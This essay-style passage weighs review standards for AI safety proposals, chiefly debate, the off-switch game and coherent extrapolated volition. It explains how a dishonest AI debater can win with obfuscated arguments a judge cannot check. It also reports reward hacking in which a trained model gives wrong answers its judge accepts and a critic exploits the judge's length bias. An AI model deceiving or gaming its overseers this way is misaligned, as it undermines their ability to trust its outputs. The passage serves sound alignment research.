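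At NeurIPS workshops in 2020 and 2021, machine learning researchers submitted an idea and a plan for testing it, and ran the experiments after reviewers had judged the plan. The workshops showed that this format is possible in machine learning, but not whether it helps reviewers choose better ideas.

A recent study of debate shows how registration limits what researchers can claim. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about detective stories and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as needless jargon or a logical fallacy. Before collecting data, the researchers registered predictions that the tricks would attract votes overall and that each of the four kinds would do so separately. The tricks together moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side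 that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers also reported that none of the four kinds had a statistically significant effect by itself. They had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may matter less.

Researchers who propose an untested method can at least state what would count as failure. Irving and colleagues based their debate proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and said that only experiments could show where this holds. But researchers can state only the failures they think of, and nobody can check a prediction about a future system until somebody builds it.

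### Lists of what must be true

Buhl and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, listed what a company would have to show before relying on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for instance by producing false results. They argue that the agent would be safe if four claims were true:

- Training has made the agent good at debate.
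- An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest once it is in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors where it uses the agent.

With such a list, different referees can examine different claims, and readers can see how much a result supports. For example, a theorem about perfect play bears mainly on the second claim. The list omits requirements nobody has thought of, and one short line can hide several hard problems. It is also too recent to have much of a track record.

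### How a liar can win a debate

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found debate's main flaw by having people debate physics problems in front of human judges. At first they found flaws that they could fix. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. They addressed this with a form of cross-examination, in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement. The copy does not know how the debate has gone since, so it cannot adapt its answer.

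*Debate update* describes a problem it could not fix, which it calls the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build a long argument containing a fatal error that neither side can find.

In a debate, a liar can make an argument that the honest debater knows is wrong but cannot pinpoint the error in. RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, provides an example. Quick tests prove that it is not prime, but nobody has publicly found its factors. Suppose a liar says it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to locate a factor to know which. The liar can keep splitting the range, and the honest debater can only repeat that there must be a mistake somewhere, which a liar could also say about a correct argument.

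Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate, because the honest side might convince a judge that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But as far as they could tell, a liar could build equally confusing arguments for every physics question they had studied. The liar picks a claim that would probably be true if the lie were true and otherwise has about a 50% chance of being true, and then argues from it. If the liar makes ten such claims and they are independent, the chance that all are true is about one in a thousand. The liar can then derive the lie from the false claims without knowing which ones they are.

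Judges cannot reliably find an error in a long argument by checking a few steps. If one step of a 1,000-step argument is wrong, checking ten steps at random finds it 1% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges may be able to trust only arguments that are short enough to search for errors, or that would still hold despite a few errors.

### Theorems written in response

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the honest agent can always win with a manageable amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. Irving also released a machine-checked proof in Lean. In *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result* (2023), he called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper a baby step.

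The drawback is that the agents have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The original game avoided this problem by exploring only one branch of the argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to exploring one branch but gives Bob an easier job. Alice still splits her argument into smaller claims, but Bob now gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose one claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If her argument hides an error that neither of them can find, she cannot reliably tell which way his probabilities are wrong, so on average she gains almost nothing by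 lying. The paper proves that Bob can do this with about as much computation as Alice uses.

Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by giving their claims low probabilities. An honest Alice therefore needs an argument whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in these probabilities, a condition called stability. A proof with 100 essential steps would fail this condition, because lowering each step's independent chance of being right from 99.9% to 99% lowers the conclusion's chance from 90% to 37%. Arguments with many independent pieces of evidence can pass. When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her claim even if it is true, which is safe but unhelpful.

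In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscation is a problem. Barnes had always worried about honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and the new method rejects many of these honest arguments. It is still unclear how many important questions have stable arguments.

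According to the July 2026 version of the paper, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error. A machine check would have caught the bad proof, but somebody would still have had to find a better definition.

Another group questioned whether debate needs two agents. *How to Avoid Debate*, which ICML accepted in 2026, notes that two AI systems may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful. It develops proofs that use only one system.

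### What the experiments found

Early experiments on debate gave mixed results, as Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Short debates in 2022 did not make judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Without hidden information, it did not consistently do better than asking the judge without a debate.

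Carro and colleagues asked people to choose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate result is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because guessing the second time would have raised accuracy to 50%. AI judges gained less consistently. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be due to chance.

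*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) may offer one reason for the mixed results. It tests five pairs of models on programming and logic problems, with the stronger model in each pair debating and the weaker one judging. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

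Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave almost all the benefit and further rounds added nothing measurable. This makes the 2018 theorem less relevant to practice, because the theorem's power comes from many rounds.

These studies measured whether debate helps a judge, but Irving and colleagues had proposed it as a way to train AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on mathematics problems by training a Gemini model to satisfy a weaker AI judge. Without a critic, the model learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

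The method worked only after Kenton and colleagues limited the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but also left less room for good objections. The researchers expect that, by default, critics will learn to exploit the judge.

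None of these three studies set out to measure how often obfuscated arguments arise. In the 2025 discussion of prover-estimator debate, one participant said that earlier follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. There is therefore still little experimental evidence about the importance of the flaw that prompted two new theorems.

### Which standard would have found the flaw

Checking the proof by machine in 2018 would not have revealed the obfuscated arguments problem, because the original theorem was true. The digit experiment could not reveal it either, because the agents could play almost perfectly. The claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie provided a good failure condition, but it became useful only when Barnes and Christiano ran the debates.

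A list of requirements for Irving and colleagues' debate proposal would have included the crucial one, that an honest agent can find the flaw in a false argument with the computing power it has. They came close to stating it when they conceded that no practical system can play perfectly and called their hope that nearly perfect play would be enough "far from a solid argument". But this was one of ten worries in their paper, alongside biased judges and agents that manipulate people, and a referee could not have known from the list which would prove most serious.

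The referee could have picked out the assumption that the theorem relied on most and searched for a counterexample, for instance by asking what happens when both agents have the same limited computing power. The RSA example needs only what computer scientists already knew in the 1970s. Barnes and Christiano say that Irving and others had raised the general problem years before the experiments. So listing requirements and then searching for counterexamples would probably have found the flaw, although only experiments could show that human debaters run into it so often.

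Even if reviewers had found the flaw, they should not have rejected the paper for it, because the theorem was correct, its assumption was explicit, and later researchers used both to design better versions of debate. The right verdict in 2018 was that debate deserved more work and that nobody should rely on it yet.

### Three proposals compared

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is harder to judge because it describes a goal for a powerful AI system rather than a way to build one. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act on those wishes where they agree with each other. The table applies the five standards to this proposal, the off-switch game and the 2018 version of debate.

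| | Off-switch game | AI safety via debate | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | Correct, with stated assumptions | Correct, but assumes unlimited computing power | None |
| Counterexamples | An overconfident robot defeats the broad claim | Obfuscated arguments defeat the practical claim | Hard to settle until someone defines agreement |
| Toy model | Easy to simulate, but with the same assumptions | Succeeded with nearly perfect play | Possible for small parts only |
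| Advance predictions | The authors warned that overconfidence would cause failure | A central claim that experiments can test | No clear failure condition |
| List of requirements | Short and mostly explicit | Long, explicit and unranked | Long and mostly unsolved |

"The Off-Switch Game" does well by these standards because its claim is narrow enough that Ryan Carey's example of the overconfident robot does not refute it. A simulation would add little, because a programmer would have to give the robot correct beliefs to reproduce the result. A more useful test would measure whether trained systems have anything like the beliefs the theorem requires.

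Coherent extrapolated volition does badly against these standards mainly because its key terms are loosely defined. Suppose a third of people rank three futures A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If two-thirds counts as agreement, the system has no best option. If nearly everyone has to agree, the system may hardly ever act. The example does not refute the proposal, because Yudkowsky expected some wishes to conflict and wanted blocking an action to be easier than approving one. But it does show that no one can assess the proposal until someone chooses a rule for what counts as agreement.

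Researchers could test a small part of the proposal by checking whether people's views on a disputed question converge as they learn more, but they have no stand-in for people who have become who they wish to be. If the public hated the result, a defender could always reply that the system had not extrapolated far enough, which would make the claim unfalsifiable. An author could prevent this by stating in advance how much disagreement would count as failure.

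The proposal also works only if people can make a system reliably pursue any goal they choose, which is a large part of the alignment problem. A reviewer could therefore reject it as a design but still value it as an answer to what a powerful AI system should aim for.

### Whether the standards reward tidiness

The main objection to these standards is that they favour tidy formal work over more important work. The off-switch game, which covers one decision by one robot, does best in the table, while coherent extrapolated volition does worst despite tackling the larger question. Researchers who want good reviews could therefore choose small problems on which they can prove something. Reviewers already seem prone to this bias, since the experts in Wen and colleagues' study often preferred the more mathematical of two methods when it had performed worse.

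The objection holds for theorems, and it would be a mistake to score a proposal by counting the standards it passes. But the objection applies much less to the other standards. ARC's researchers rarely state a proposal or a counterexample with full precision, and ask only that somebody could if a dispute required it. Buhl and colleagues' list is in plain English. An author with a vague but important idea can say what it depends on and what would count against it without proving anything.

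Formal work can also make relevance easier to question. Because Irving and colleagues stated a theorem, they had to specify how much computing power the agents had, and that assumption turned out to be the proposal's weakest point. If they had only argued that truth tends to win debates, a critic would have had more trouble finding what to attack.

None of the five standards measures importance, so reviewers have to judge it separately. They could ask what a developer could do if the claim were true, and what else the developer would need. From the off-switch game, a developer would learn one condition under which a robot has no reason to resist shutdown, but would still need a way to give a trained system suitable beliefs. Reviewers will disagree about how important that is, as Rohin Shah and Nate Soares did about sharp left turns, and an editor can publish the disagreement instead of averaging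 it into a score.
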